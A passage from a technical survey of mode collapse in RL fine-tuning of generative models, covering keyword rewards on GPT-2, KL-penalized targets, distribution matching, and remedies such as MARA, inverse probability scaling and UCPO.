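Rewards computed directly from pixels are even easier to analyze than file size. *Pixel-wise RL on Diffusion Models* (2024) penalized the amount of blue in each pixel, using Stable Diffusion v1.4 and 64 samples of the prompt "red taxi in traffic". The method rewards each part of the picture separately, whereas DDPO gives the whole picture one reward. Blue decreased and the scene remained intact. The experiment is too small to provide much evidence about collapse. The reward is also easy to satisfy, since a picture can show almost anything without blue, and a red taxi has little blue to remove.

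Clark and colleagues used DRaFT to reward a model for pictures that differed from copies of themselves rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, measuring the difference as the squared distance between pixels. Quarter-turns carry each position in a square picture to three others, and the squared differences among these four are greatest when two have full brightness and two have none. The same holds separately for red, green and blue, so a picture in pure, saturated colors can score as high as one in black and white. The trained model produced stylized black-and-white pictures. The reward explains the extreme contrast but not the missing color, which probably came from the base model, since black-and-white drawings are far more common in its training data than pictures made only of opposite, saturated colors.

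## Requiring a word in generated text

A keyword reward is 1 if a text contains a given word, such as "amazing", and 0 otherwise, whereas rewards for an image's file size or redness vary by degree. The main experiments date from 2020 to 2022 and used GPT-2 small, a language model with 117 million parameters. It was small even then, so the exact numbers are now only of historical interest. The problem they address is still current, because training on mathematics often uses the same all-or-nothing reward, with a program that marks each answer right or wrong.

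### Why the average reward cannot choose

The average keyword reward is the probability that the policy includes the word. A policy that always writes "We had an amazing day" scores 1, and so does one that writes reviews, letters and news stories of every kind, provided each contains the word. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that the objective is flat over all such policies, so it has infinitely many maxima and does not favor any one of them.

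The reward's flatness also affects training. REINFORCE compares each text's reward with the average, so once every text contains the word, every reward equals the average and the updates stop. The policy then stays at the first maximum it reached, and which maximum that is depends on the optimizer, even though the reward has no errors.

One of the maxima has a special claim. Let A be the probability that a text from the base model contains the word. The filtered model is the base model conditioned on the word being present:

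filtered(y) = base(y) / A if y contains the word, and 0 otherwise

Generating texts with the base model and discarding those without the word gives samples from the filtered model. If a review and a letter both contain the word, and the base model is three times as likely to write the review as the letter, the filtered model is too.

The filtered model is also the closest to the base model of all the policies that always include the word. For any such policy q, base(y) equals A · filtered(y) on every text q can produce, so

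KL(q ‖ base) = KL(q ‖ filtered) + log(1/A)

The last term is the same for every q, and the first is zero only when q is the filtered model. Always including the word therefore requires a KL divergence from the original model of at least log(1/A), which is about 6.9 for a word that appears in one text in a thousand.

A KL penalty breaks the tie in favor of this policy. In the target distribution, every text with the word gets the same factor, exp(1/β), so these texts keep their relative probabilities from the base model. The only thing β changes is how often the word appears:

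share of texts with the word = A · exp(1/β) / ( 1 − A + A · exp(1/β) )

As β shrinks, this share approaches 1 and the target approaches the filtered model. A small β concentrates the target on the highest-scoring texts when rewards are graded, but with a keyword reward the target keeps the full variety of texts that contain the word, however small β is. If a trained policy has much less variety than the filtered model, something other than the target caused the loss.

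The formula also shows why a value of β means little without the base model's success rate. Dymetman calculates that making 90% of outputs valid (here, making them contain the word) requires a β of 0.23 if the base model succeeds 10% of the time and 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. Dymetman therefore suggests that experimenters choose the success rate they want and calculate β from it.

### The case for treating it as inference

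Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning is the right way to think about this problem, and Korbak and colleagues argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that it is not. They build on two earlier points, that pure reward maximization can leave a model producing only a single text and that the target under a KL penalty is a Bayesian posterior.

Before training, the odds that a text contains the word are A to 1 − A. In the Bayesian reading, the keyword reward is evidence that multiplies these odds by exp(1/β). As β approaches 0, the evidence becomes conclusive and the update rules out every text without the word, which gives the filtered model.

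Korbak and colleagues then argue that the KL-penalized objective only happens to coincide with reinforcement learning. If the goal is to approximate a chosen distribution, there are other ways to do it, some of which don't maximize a reward. They conclude that reinforcement learning is not an adequate framework for fine-tuning language models.

PPO with a KL penalty makes the same updates under either description, and the reinterpretation doesn't guarantee that a run will end near the posterior. The argument is most useful for the alternatives it suggests, one of which researchers had already tried on keywords.

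### Distribution matching

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, specified the filtered model first and then trained a policy to match it. Their method, generation with distributional control (GDC), minimizes the forward KL divergence, KL(filtered ‖ π). The reverse divergence, KL(π ‖ filtered), can't be used for this because it is infinite for every policy they could train. A language model gives every text some probability, including texts without the word, which have zero probability under the filtered model.

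Both REINFORCE and GDC sample texts and change their probabilities, but they weight the texts differently. In the simplest version, with texts from the current policy, the weights are:

- REINFORCE: r(y) − average reward
- Distribution matching: r(y) · base(y) / π(y) − A

REINFORCE gives the same weight to every text that contains the word. Distribution matching gives less weight to texts that the policy produces too often compared with the base model, and more to those it produces too rarely. If the policy starts to repeat one sentence, that sentence's probability π(y) rises and its weight falls, eventually below zero. The weight is zero for every text containing the word only when the policy equals the filtered model.

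In practice, GDC samples texts from a saved copy of the policy and replaces the copy when the current policy seems closer to the target. The original version also lacked the "− A" term. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) added it and called the result GDC++. The term leaves the average update unchanged but makes individual updates less noisy. With batches of 256 texts, GDC++ got "amazing" into half its texts after a million samples, while GDC never reached half.

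Matching a distribution also allows goals that a reward for single texts cannot express. When a version of GPT-2 was trained on Wikipedia biographies, only 7.4% of the biographies it generated were about women. Khalifa and colleagues set a target of 50%, and GDC raised the share to about 36%.

### What happened to GPT-2

Khalifa and colleagues tested nine words. "US", "China" and "Canada" each appeared in 2 to 7 of every 1,000 base-model texts, "amazing", "restaurant" and "Paris" in roughly 1 in 1,000 or 2,000, and "Vampire", "Wikileaks" and "amusing" in fewer than 1 in 10,000. They also ran four tests with lists of words and four with classifiers, making 17 tests in total. They compared GDC with REINFORCE, with PPO plus a KL penalty, and with a second version of REINFORCE described below.

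Plain REINFORCE quickly learned to include the words and moved very far from GPT-2. For "Vampire", its typical output was a short opening followed by the word "Vampire" over and over. One such text made up 1,576 of 10,000 samples. Repeating the word doesn't increase the reward, so the reward doesn't directly explain the repetition. The repetition probably arises because making the word more likely at every position is an easy way to ensure that it appears somewhere. If each of 25 positions had an independent 20% chance of being the word, 99.6% of texts would contain it.

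The second version of REINFORCE tried to fix this by rewarding fluency too. Its reward was the base model's probability of the text if the word was present, and zero otherwise. This breaks the tie between texts that contain the word, but it favors a single text, the most probable one. The trained policy produced the same fluent line of trading-card rules, about a "Vampire creature", in all 10,000 samples. Measuring repetition within each text would reveal little of this problem.

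PPO with a KL penalty scored slightly higher than GDC on average reward over the 17 tests but had less variety and less stable training. In five tests it often lost most of its variety across samples. In one of these, which used a classifier to reward very positive text, two sentences made up 80% of the samples. The more common one was "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" PPO could also fail to produce a required word. None of the eight PPO samples in the paper for "Wikileaks" contains it.

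Korbak and colleagues repeated the comparison with "amazing" and "WikiLeaks" and published exact figures. Self-BLEU-5 measures how many phrases the texts share, so higher values mean less variety. Distinct-1 falls when words repeat within a text. The column for the lowest possible KL is calculated from the paper's figures, as explained below the table.

| | Texts with the word | KL from base | Lowest possible KL at that rate | Self-BLEU-5 | Distinct-1 |
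|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **"amazing"** | | | | | |
| Base model | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| REINFORCE | 100% | 78.39 | 6.0 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 82% | 5.88 | 4.5 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| GDC | 65% | 5.06 | 3.3 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| GDC++ | 69% | 4.74 | 3.5 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| **"WikiLeaks"** | | | | | |
| Base model | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| REINFORCE | 100% | 117.24 | 8.5 | 0.97 | 0.38 |
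| PPO with KL penalty | 68% | 6.03 | 5.2 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| GDC | 75% | 7.96 | 5.8 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| GDC++ | 77% | 7.53 | 6.0 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

A typical stretch of the REINFORCE output for "amazing" reads "so amazing and amazing they so amazing for my gif this amazing one". No text appeared twice in the "amazing" samples, so counting exact duplicates would not have revealed the damage. For "WikiLeaks", one text reached the words "vice president" and then repeated "committee chair" to the end.

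The lowest possible KL comes from a formula in Dymetman's paper. A policy that includes the word with probability μ must have a KL divergence from the base model of at least

μ · log( μ/A ) + (1 − μ) · log( (1 − μ)/(1 − A) )

Korbak and colleagues report a divergence of 6.02 between the filtered model and the base model for "amazing" and 8.54 for "WikiLeaks". Since this divergence equals log(1/A), the words must appear in about 1 in 410 and 1 in 5,100 base-model texts. (The paper's text gives much lower frequencies, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. With those, the success rates in the PPO rows would require a divergence above 7, more than the team measured.)

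A policy with a KL of 6 could have included "amazing" in every text and kept all the variety of the filtered model, so REINFORCE's KL of 78 was about 13 times as large as it needed to be. The reward was the same in every run, so it can't explain the difference.

The comparison between PPO and distribution matching is much closer. For "amazing", PPO exceeded the lowest possible KL by 1.4, and GDC++ exceeded it by 1.2. For "WikiLeaks", PPO exceeded it by less than GDC++ did. Distribution matching has a clearer advantage in KL(filtered ‖ π), which was 4.56 for PPO and 2.10 for GDC++ on "amazing". Texts without the word account for only 0.2 of PPO's figure, so most of it comes from kinds of "amazing" text that PPO had made too rare. But GDC++ is trained to reduce this quantity, so its lower figure is unsurprising.

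Some of PPO's trouble came from how the team set the penalty. The algorithm adjusted β during training to hold the KL near 6, and the KL ended between 5.88 and 6.03 on all six tasks in which every text had to meet a condition. This target was too strict for "WikiLeaks", since no policy with a KL of 6 can include the word in more than about 77% of texts. Another task required a word from a list of science words, which 6% of base-model texts already contained, and there the target was too loose. Always including one of these words requires a KL of only 2.79, but PPO reached 5.88. The excess was drift that the condition did not require, and the Self-BLEU-5 score rose from 0.81 to 0.90.

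Distribution matching left many texts without the word. To test whether GPT-2 could do better, Khalifa and colleagues generated a million texts, kept the 4,600 that contained "amazing", and used ordinary fine-tuning to train the model on most of them. The model predicted held-out texts best when 56% of the texts it generated contained the word. Further training raised the rate, but the model began to memorize its examples. Khalifa and colleagues took this as a hint that GPT-2 can't represent the filtered model. The evidence is weak because about 4,100 short training texts are few enough to memorize, and a larger collection might have allowed a higher rate.

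### When the policy cannot represent the filtered model

A language model may be unable to represent the filtered model exactly. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so to match the filtered model, it must weight each possible next token by the probability that the required word will appear in the finished text. Dymetman cites a proof that for some base models and simple pass-or-fail rules, no model that writes token by token can do this. Researchers suspect the same is true when the rule is that a word must appear, but they have not proved it. Repeating a single valid text is easy by comparison, because the model only has to memorize that text's tokens in order.

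Dymetman's analysis concerns what the KL-penalized objective J prefers when the filtered model is out of reach. For two policies π₁ and π₂ with success rates μ₁ and μ₂,

J(π₁) − J(π₂) = (μ₁ − μ₂) − β · [ KL(π₁ ‖ base) − KL(π₂ ‖ base) ]

As β shrinks, the second term vanishes and any advantage in success rate decides the comparison, no matter how much variety it costs.

Dymetman's example has five possible outputs, and the first three are valid. The base model gives the five outputs probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, so A is 0.5. The table compares four fixed policies. The distance from the filtered model is the total variation distance, which is the amount of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The values of J follow from the formula.

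| | Probabilities of the five outputs | Valid | Distance from filtered model | J at β = 0.1 | J at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0 | 100% | 0 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| First output only | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 100% | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Near-copy of filtered model | 0.19, 0.41, 0.33, 0.03, 0.04 | 93% | 0.07 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Lopsided policy | 0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01 | 98% | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.97 |

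The filtered model scores highest at both values of β. Among the remaining policies, the near-copy scores highest at β = 0.1 but lowest at β = 0.01, below a policy that produces only one output. The lopsided policy outscores the near-copy when β is below about 0.064. Lowering β brings the target closer to the filtered model but also raises the objective's ranking of policies that are further from that model.

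This example only ranks given policies. To see what training does, Dymetman used sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and called a sequence valid if its first and last tokens matched. Nine of the 27 sequences are valid, and the base model produced a valid sequence 35% of the time. The policy's choice of third token could depend only on the second, so the policy couldn't represent the filtered model. With so few sequences, the updates were exact, without sampling noise.

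At β = 0.2, the trained policy put 97% of its probability on the sequences 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. By the effective-number measure used earlier, the base model had about 22 different sequences, the filtered model about 7, and the policy at the smallest β about 1. The same pattern appeared with eight randomly generated base models.

The restricted policy family explains only part of this collapse. Since the third token depends only on the second, a policy that is always valid must pair each middle token with one fixed outer token, so it can produce at most three different sequences. This accounts for the fall from nine valid sequences to three. The further fall to one is a failure of the optimizer. The family also contains a policy that produces 000, 111 and 222 in proportion to their base probabilities. This policy is just as valid as one that produces only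 000, and it has a smaller KL from the base model, so its J is higher at every β.

Another of Dymetman's results supports this reading. Training at small β still collapsed when the policy could use both earlier tokens and so could represent the filtered model exactly. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the problem. Dymetman attributes this collapse to the path of training, in which the strong early push towards validity moves the policy to a single output before the KL penalty has much effect.

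Distribution matching avoided the collapse in the restricted family but barely improved validity. The policy closest to the filtered model in forward KL kept the variety, but it was valid only 39% of the time, compared with 35% for the base model. When a policy family can't represent the filtered model, the choice of divergence determines whether the policy loses variety or validity.

### From keywords to proofs

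This trade-off matters in practice when models are trained on mathematics. Dymetman describes growing evidence that models trained on right-or-wrong rewards become more accurate on a single attempt but solve fewer problems when allowed many attempts, sometimes fewer than the base model. A model that has narrowed to one style of solution fails repeatedly on problems that need a different one.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, applied the keyword approach to this problem. Their target is again the filtered model, which gives incorrect answers zero probability and keeps the relative probabilities of the correct ones. They train towards it with α-divergences, a family of measures that runs from the forward KL, as α approaches 0, to the reverse KL, as α approaches 1. Their choice of α sets the balance between keeping variety and concentrating on likely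 successes.

They tested the method on theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every proof. It covered more of the benchmark than any earlier method they compared, and gave the best available combinations of coverage and precision. According to Dymetman's summary, lower values of α gave more diversity. The lesson from requiring a keyword therefore also holds for proofs, where greater coverage still reduces precision somewhat.

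Most of this evidence comes from closely connected researchers, and Dymetman is an author of both keyword papers and the Lean study. Dymetman cites a separate team that attributed lost diversity to the reverse KL. When that team replaced it with the forward KL or a related measure, its models did better both with a single attempt and with many. The trade-off may therefore be less strict in practice than in the three-token example.

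## Several answers with the same reward

Countless texts can satisfy a keyword reward, so it is hard to measure how much variety a trained model has lost. If only two answers are valid, the loss can be measured by counting how often the model gives each. GX-Chen and colleagues did this with a language model trained to write 1 or 2, with the same reward for both answers.

### The 1-or-2 task

The three-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B was prompted to choose 1 or 2 uniformly at random and to put its reasoning and its answer inside separate tags. A correctly formatted 1 or 2 earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. No program could check randomness from a single answer, so the reward does not depend on it, and a model that always answers 1 earns as much as one that follows the prompt.

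The team used several random seeds and values of β from 0.001 to 0.1. Most runs reached an average reward of about 1, so the model learned the format. All but one of the ordinary runs also settled on a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already preferred.

### What the target distribution requires

By the ratio formula, the logarithm of the odds between two outputs a and b under the target is its value under the base model plus ( r(a) − r(b) ) / β. With unequal rewards and a small β, the reward term dominates, which is how a gap of 0.1 became a factor of about 10^43 at β = 0.001. When the rarer output has the higher reward, the two terms pull in opposite directions and cancel at

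β = ( r(b) − r(a) ) / ( log base(a) − log base(b) )

The 0.132 in GX-Chen and colleagues' artificial problem is the reward gap, 0.25, divided by the gap in log-probability, 1.90.

If the rewards are equal, the reward term is zero at every β, so the target keeps the base model's ratio. The team confirmed this in a simulation with 100 possible tokens. One correct answer was 15 times as likely as another under the base model and remained so after training.

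The same holds for the language model, as it did for texts that contain a keyword. If the base model writes 1 three times as often as 2, so does the target. Reversing the penalty to KL(base ‖ π), which some GRPO code may estimate by accident, changes the target to

p(y) = β · base(y) / ( Λ − r(y) )

where Λ is a constant larger than the highest reward. Two outputs with equal rewards again keep their base ratio.

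### How much of the collapse the target explains

The paper's title says that KL-regularized reinforcement learning is "designed to mode collapse". The ratio formula supports this when rewards are unequal and β is small. When rewards are equal, the claim depends on what counts as collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues call a distribution multimodal only if all its high-reward outputs have high probability. By that standard, a base model that writes 1 a hundred times as often as 2 has only one mode, and so does a target that copies it. But the target doesn't remove any variety that the base model had.

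The claim also became stronger between versions. In the October 2025 introduction, GX-Chen and colleagues limited the equal-reward case to correct answers with "vastly different" probabilities under the base model. In the revised abstract for the ICLR 2026 conference, they write without that limit that the objective induces collapse "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used." On their project page, they describe collapse as the result of "correctly matching the optimal target distribution." With equal rewards, matching that distribution produces collapse only if the base model had nearly collapsed already.

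*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) makes the opposite error. From the same formula for the target, it concludes that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every output that the base model can produce keeps a probability above zero. But that probability can be tiny, such as 10^−43, so the model can still collapse in practice.

The base model's odds of writing 1 rather than 2 would settle the matter for this task, but GX-Chen and colleagues say only that 1 was likelier. The formula shows what a correctly trained policy would do at various odds:

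| Base model's odds of 1 against 2 | Share of 2s in the target | Effective number of answers | Chance of no 2 in 100 valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 25% | 1.75 | less than one in a trillion |
| 9 to 1 | 10% | 1.38 | 0.003% |
| 99 to 1 | 1% | 1.06 | 37% |
| 999 to 1 | 0.1% | 1.01 | 90% |

Only at odds of about 100 to 1 or more would the target itself look like a collapsed model.

Some evidence suggests that the optimizer was partly responsible. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, but the others settled on 2, even though no value of β makes 2 more common than 1 in the target.

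The objective also does little to prevent such failures, even though it has a single correct solution. At odds of 3 to 1, a policy that always writes 1 falls short of the best possible J by β · log(4/3), and one that always writes 2 falls short by β · log 4. At β = 0.01 these shortfalls are 0.003 and 0.014, while a single malformed answer loses a full point of reward.

### Mode-anchored reward augmentation

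GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy is to change the reward so that the target gives all good answers the same probability. They call the method mode-anchored reward augmentation (MARA). In each round of training, it works as follows:

1. Sample a batch of outputs from the policy and compute their rewards.
2. Mark as good every output whose reward is at least a threshold τ.
3. Choose as the anchor, z, the good output that the base model is most likely to produce.
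4. Replace the reward of each good output y with r(z) + β · ( log base(z) − log base(y) ).
5. Leave the other rewards unchanged and update the policy as usual, including the KL penalty.

Step 4 gives a good output a larger bonus the rarer it is under the base model. Putting the new reward into the formula for the target gives

base(y) · exp( new reward / β ) = base(z) · exp( r(z)/β )

The right-hand side doesn't depend on y, so all good outputs end up equally likely. The bonus can be tiny. If the base model is three times as likely to produce the anchor as a text ending in 2, then at β = 0.01 the bonus for that text is 0.01 · log 3, or about 0.011.

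In the 1-or-2 task, many MARA runs learned to write 1 and 2 about equally often, and they learned the format as well as the ordinary runs did. This is the best evidence for the team's explanation, because MARA changes only the target of the algorithm. The penalty is as strong as in ordinary training, but it pulls the odds of 1 against 2 towards even odds instead of the base model's odds. If the base model's odds had been close to even, runs with the two methods should have collapsed about equally often.

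The most likely explanation therefore involves both causes. The base model probably wrote 2 so rarely that the target gave it little probability, and chance then eliminated it, or in a few runs 1. The policy must still have written some 2s early on, because MARA can only raise the reward of answers that appear in a batch.

### Whether expected return is to blame

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* argues that collapse follows from maximizing average reward, whatever the exploration method or regularization. Its model is a policy that chooses directly among outcomes. Each outcome i has an adjustable score, and its probability pᵢ is the exponential of the score divided by the sum of all the exponentials. If training follows the exact gradient of the average reward r̄, each score changes at the rate pᵢ · (rᵢ − r̄), so

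rate of change of log( pᵢ/pⱼ ) = pᵢ · (rᵢ − r̄) − pⱼ · (rⱼ − r̄)

Common outcomes get larger updates because each update is multiplied by pᵢ. The paper concludes that the most common outcome must eventually take all the probability, even when rewards are equal.

In the 1-or-2 task, r̄ is the share of valid answers, and for the two valid answers the right-hand side becomes (1 − r̄) · (pᵢ − pⱼ). The ratio between the more common answer and the other therefore grows only while the model still makes mistakes. Suppose the base model writes 1 in 20% of cases, 2 in 10%, and something malformed in 70%. Solving the equations without a KL penalty shows that 1 goes from twice as likely as 2 at the start to 5 times as likely when 90% of answers are valid, 14 times at 99%, and 43 times at 99.9%. If the model had started with 90% valid answers and 1 twice as likely as 2, then 1 would be only 4 times as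 likely at 99%. Training on expected return increases the imbalance, but complete collapse onto one answer takes unlimited training.

Exact gradients also can't explain why a run would settle on the initially rarer answer, but random sampling can. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) trained a small artificial policy with three correct outputs, using GRPO without a KL penalty. The policy collapsed onto the output that was initially most likely, or onto an arbitrary one when all three started out equally likely. An answer that happens to appear more often in one batch is reinforced more, so it appears more often in the next. An answer that becomes rare is then missing from most batches, and training can't reinforce it when it isn't sampled. With 16 samples per prompt, an answer with a probability of 1% is missing from 85% of batches.

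Lochab and colleagues compare this process to a Pólya urn, in which one draws a ball, returns it and adds another of the same color. In the standard version, the colors settle at random proportions and none disappears, so the analogy explains arbitrary imbalance better than total collapse.

*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a policy with several equally good options and one bad one, and presents a proof that REINFORCE and GRPO without a KL penalty converge to a single good option with probability 1. The proof does not establish how quickly this happens. GRPO makes no update when every answer in a group is correct, so the collapse can become extremely slow once mistakes are rare.

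Under REINFORCE, the collapse may also not be permanent. Their version subtracts no baseline, so it keeps updating even when every answer is correct. When two correct options have even odds, each sample is equally likely to raise or lower the log-odds by the same amount. The odds therefore move randomly, and the reward doesn't prevent them from returning toward even after a collapse. But they change slowly when one option is rare, so the policy should still spend most of its time close to collapse.

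Dang and colleagues prove that if REINFORCE with a KL penalty converges, the good options keep their initial proportions. This agrees with the ratio formula and contradicts the claim that expected return causes collapse whatever the regularization. The equation for the log-ratio describes only the reward's part of the update, and the penalty adds a term that pulls the odds back towards those of the base model. In practice the pull may be too weak. According to Lochab and colleagues, *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) shows that training amplifies the base model's imbalance among correct answers even with a KL penalty.

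The choice of algorithm also affects how much variety a model loses. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that basic policy-gradient training made models' answers to planning problems less varied, and that Q-learning, which learns to predict the value of each possible action, reduced this effect.

### Paying more for rare answers

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its probability, a method called inverse probability scaling (IPS). This cancels the factor pᵢ in the update. The policy then converges to one where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, so outcomes with equal rewards become equally likely.

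With GRPO, the method estimates each outcome's probability from its frequency in the group, with a minimum to prevent extreme rewards. Suppose 16 samples contain twelve 1s, three 2s and one malformed answer. Each 1 gets a reward of 1/0.75, or 1.33, and each 2 gets 1/0.1875, or 5.33. The reward for a 1 is below the group average of 2, so GRPO makes 1 less likely even though it is correct.

In one test, a policy moved through a grid towards one of two end points, A and B, which had equal rewards. Thirty-five paths led to A and seven to B. A policy trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus found both early in training, but by the end it reached A nearly 100% of the time. If all 42 paths were equally likely, it would reach A only 83% of the time, so the number of paths doesn't fully explain the result. A policy trained using IPS reached A and B about equally often, but used only a few of the paths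 to each.

The paper also describes fine-tuning Gemma-3 4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, on HypoSpace, a benchmark that lists every valid answer to each problem. The score is the share of those answers that the trained model finds. FlowRL is an earlier method that also aims for probabilities proportional to reward.

| | GRPO | FlowRL | GRPO with IPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit the data | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
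| 3D structures that fit a view from above | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Boolean expressions that fit the data | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

All three methods used a KL penalty. IPS has a large advantage, but without a score for the untrained model, we can't tell how much of GRPO's narrowness came from training. IPS is also sensitive to its settings. Across 15 combinations of group size and minimum frequency, its score on causal graphs ranged from 17.6% to 43.9%, and the table reports the highest score.

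Lochab and colleagues' remedy, uniform-correct policy optimization (UCPO), keeps the total credit for correct responses fixed and gives more of it to those the policy is less likely to produce. They tested it on three models with up to seven billion parameters and five mathematics benchmarks. Compared with GRPO, UCPO raised the average share of problems solved within 64 attempts by 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points. Single-attempt accuracy barely changed for the two larger models and fell by 2 points for the smallest. The largest gain, 13 points for Qwen2.5-7B on the AIME 2024 competition, is four of its 30 problems.

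Dang and colleagues instead try to preserve variety before reinforcement learning begins, since the KL-penalized target can't restore proportions that earlier training has distorted. They average the weights of an early and a late checkpoint from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from worked examples. The averaged model improved more steadily under GRPO, and with less data, than the late checkpoint did.

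### The update equation

Alex Turner and Michael Einhorn (2023) made an earlier argument against the usual update in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*. They consider a model that continues "We had a" with either "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for a reward of 0.5. The update depends on the advantage, which is the reward minus the reward the model expected. In their example, the expected reward always equals the last reward received.

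The expectation starts at 0. The model writes "wedding", the advantage is 1, and "wedding" becomes more likely. The expectation is now 1. When the model next writes "party", the advantage is −0.5, so "party" becomes less likely and the expectation drops to 0.5. The reward for the next "wedding" is then above the expectation again, so "wedding" becomes still more likely, although its reward hasn't changed. This can continue until the model almost always writes "wedding".

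Turner and Einhorn propose subtracting the expected reward for the particular word the model chose. Once the model has learned that "wedding" earns 1, writing it again has no further effect. The total rise in each word's score therefore equals its reward, and an initially even choice becomes about 62% "wedding" and 38% "party". These are the same proportions that a KL penalty with β = 1 would target, but this method reaches them without the penalty. If the rewards were equal, the initial proportions would not change.

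The argument only partly explains collapse in the 1-or-2 task. If every answer earns 1, the expectation reaches 1 after the first answer and all later advantages are zero. Malformed answers prevent this because each one lowers the expectation, so the next correct answer is reinforced again. As in the analysis of expected return, the pressure toward collapse depends on the model still making mistakes.

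One commenter on the post objected that the fluctuating expectation comes from a fixed learning rate and doesn't cause collapse. Turner replied that the new rule converges even with a fixed learning rate. Both points can be true. The new rule removes the problem in this example, but a policy that maximizes average reward would end up always writing "wedding" even if its expectation were perfectly accurate.

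There is little experimental support. Einhorn trained a very small transformer to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. PPO immediately learned the best strategy, alternating between cooperation and defection. With the new rule, the model kept a mixture of moves, but results varied between runs and the model may have been drifting towards random play. Turner came to think that RLHF was less responsible for collapse in language models than he had believed when he developed the argument.

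### Strategy collapse in reasoning

All these analyses treat answers as separate options, but a language model uses the same parameters for every problem, so training on one solution changes the probability of others. Huang, Xu and Li (2026) base their theory on this effect in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*. For each response, they find the direction of parameter change that would make it more likely. If the directions for two responses point the same way, reinforcing one also reinforces the other. They define a strategy as a group of responses whose probabilities rise and fall together. On a set of mathematics problems, these groups largely matched recognizable solution methods.

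Their main theorem is that GRPO and two related algorithms will, with high probability, concentrate on a single strategy for each problem. The proof assumes that different strategies almost never have exactly the same fitness. A strategy's fitness is how much training on all the problems together favors it. Because the problems share one network, two correct solutions can earn the same reward on one problem and still have unequal fitness if one of the methods also works on many other problems. Training would favor a general method, such as brute-force calculation, over a specialized one.

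By a second theorem, a fixed KL penalty can't prevent this if the gap in effective reward between the two best strategies is large enough relative to β. This is the ratio formula again, with fitness in place of reward. If the two strategies are equally likely under the base model, the better one gets 99% of the probability in the target distribution once the gap exceeds 4.6 times β. The theorem is consistent with the equal-reward result because the gap comes from the training dynamics, not from the program that marks the answers.

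Huang and colleagues link the loss of strategies to a sudden drop in accuracy after an initial rise. They argue that a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to stay accurate. On the AIME 2026 competition, all the standard methods they tested eventually failed this way, including GRPO with a KL penalty. GPQA, a set of science questions with four options each, was an exception. Their theory allows for this because the minimum applies only when different problems rarely share an answer.

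The proposed remedy, Mesh Learning, suggests four strategies to the model for each training problem and penalizes uneven growth among them. With Qwen3-4B, it raised accuracy on AIME 2026 to 56.7%, from 43.3% for the best standard training methods. Adding the suggested strategies alone to the standard methods brought little or no improvement, so most of the gain came from balancing the strategies. This result supports the remedy more directly than it supports the theory, whose proof depends on many approximations about the relative sizes of quantities such as the learning rate and the response length.

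### MARA with a learned reward

GX-Chen and colleagues also tested MARA on open-ended conversation. They added it to RLOO, a form of REINFORCE that compares each reward with the average for the other responses to the same prompt. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The learned preference reward came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B. A learned reward has no natural threshold for a good answer, so they set τ in each batch to a high percentile of the sampled rewards.

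The trained models wrote ten responses to each prompt in a separate test set, and a different reward model scored them. Phrase variety measures how rarely word sequences repeat, and variety of meaning is the average distance between numerical summaries of the responses. The last row estimates how many of the ten responses differed in content. Higher is better in every row. The two MARA columns differ in the direction of the KL penalty.

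| | Base model | GRPO | RLOO | MARA, reverse KL | MARA, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 10.94 | 14.80 | 15.56 | 15.42 | 15.33 |
| Separate reward | 1.166 ± 0.076 | 1.317 ± 0.102 | 1.280 ± 0.100 | 1.451 ± 0.103 | 1.604 ± 0.113 |
| Phrase variety | 0.413 ± 0.015 | 0.497 ± 0.014 | 0.514 ± 0.014 | 0.543 ± 0.014 | 0.568 ± 0.012 |
| Variety of meaning | 0.220 ± 0.009 | 0.193 ± 0.009 | 0.192 ± 0.008 | 0.186 ± 0.008 | 0.193 ± 0.009 |
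| Distinct responses | 4.01 ± 0.254 | 3.96 ± 0.249 | 3.88 ± 0.243 | 4.14 ± 0.233 | 4.62 ± 0.258 |

MARA partly carried over. The forward-KL version had the highest separate reward, the most varied phrases and the most distinct responses, but slightly lower training reward. It beat RLOO on separate reward and distinct responses by about twice the standard error, if the errors are independent. The reverse-KL version's lead on those two measures is within the margin of error.

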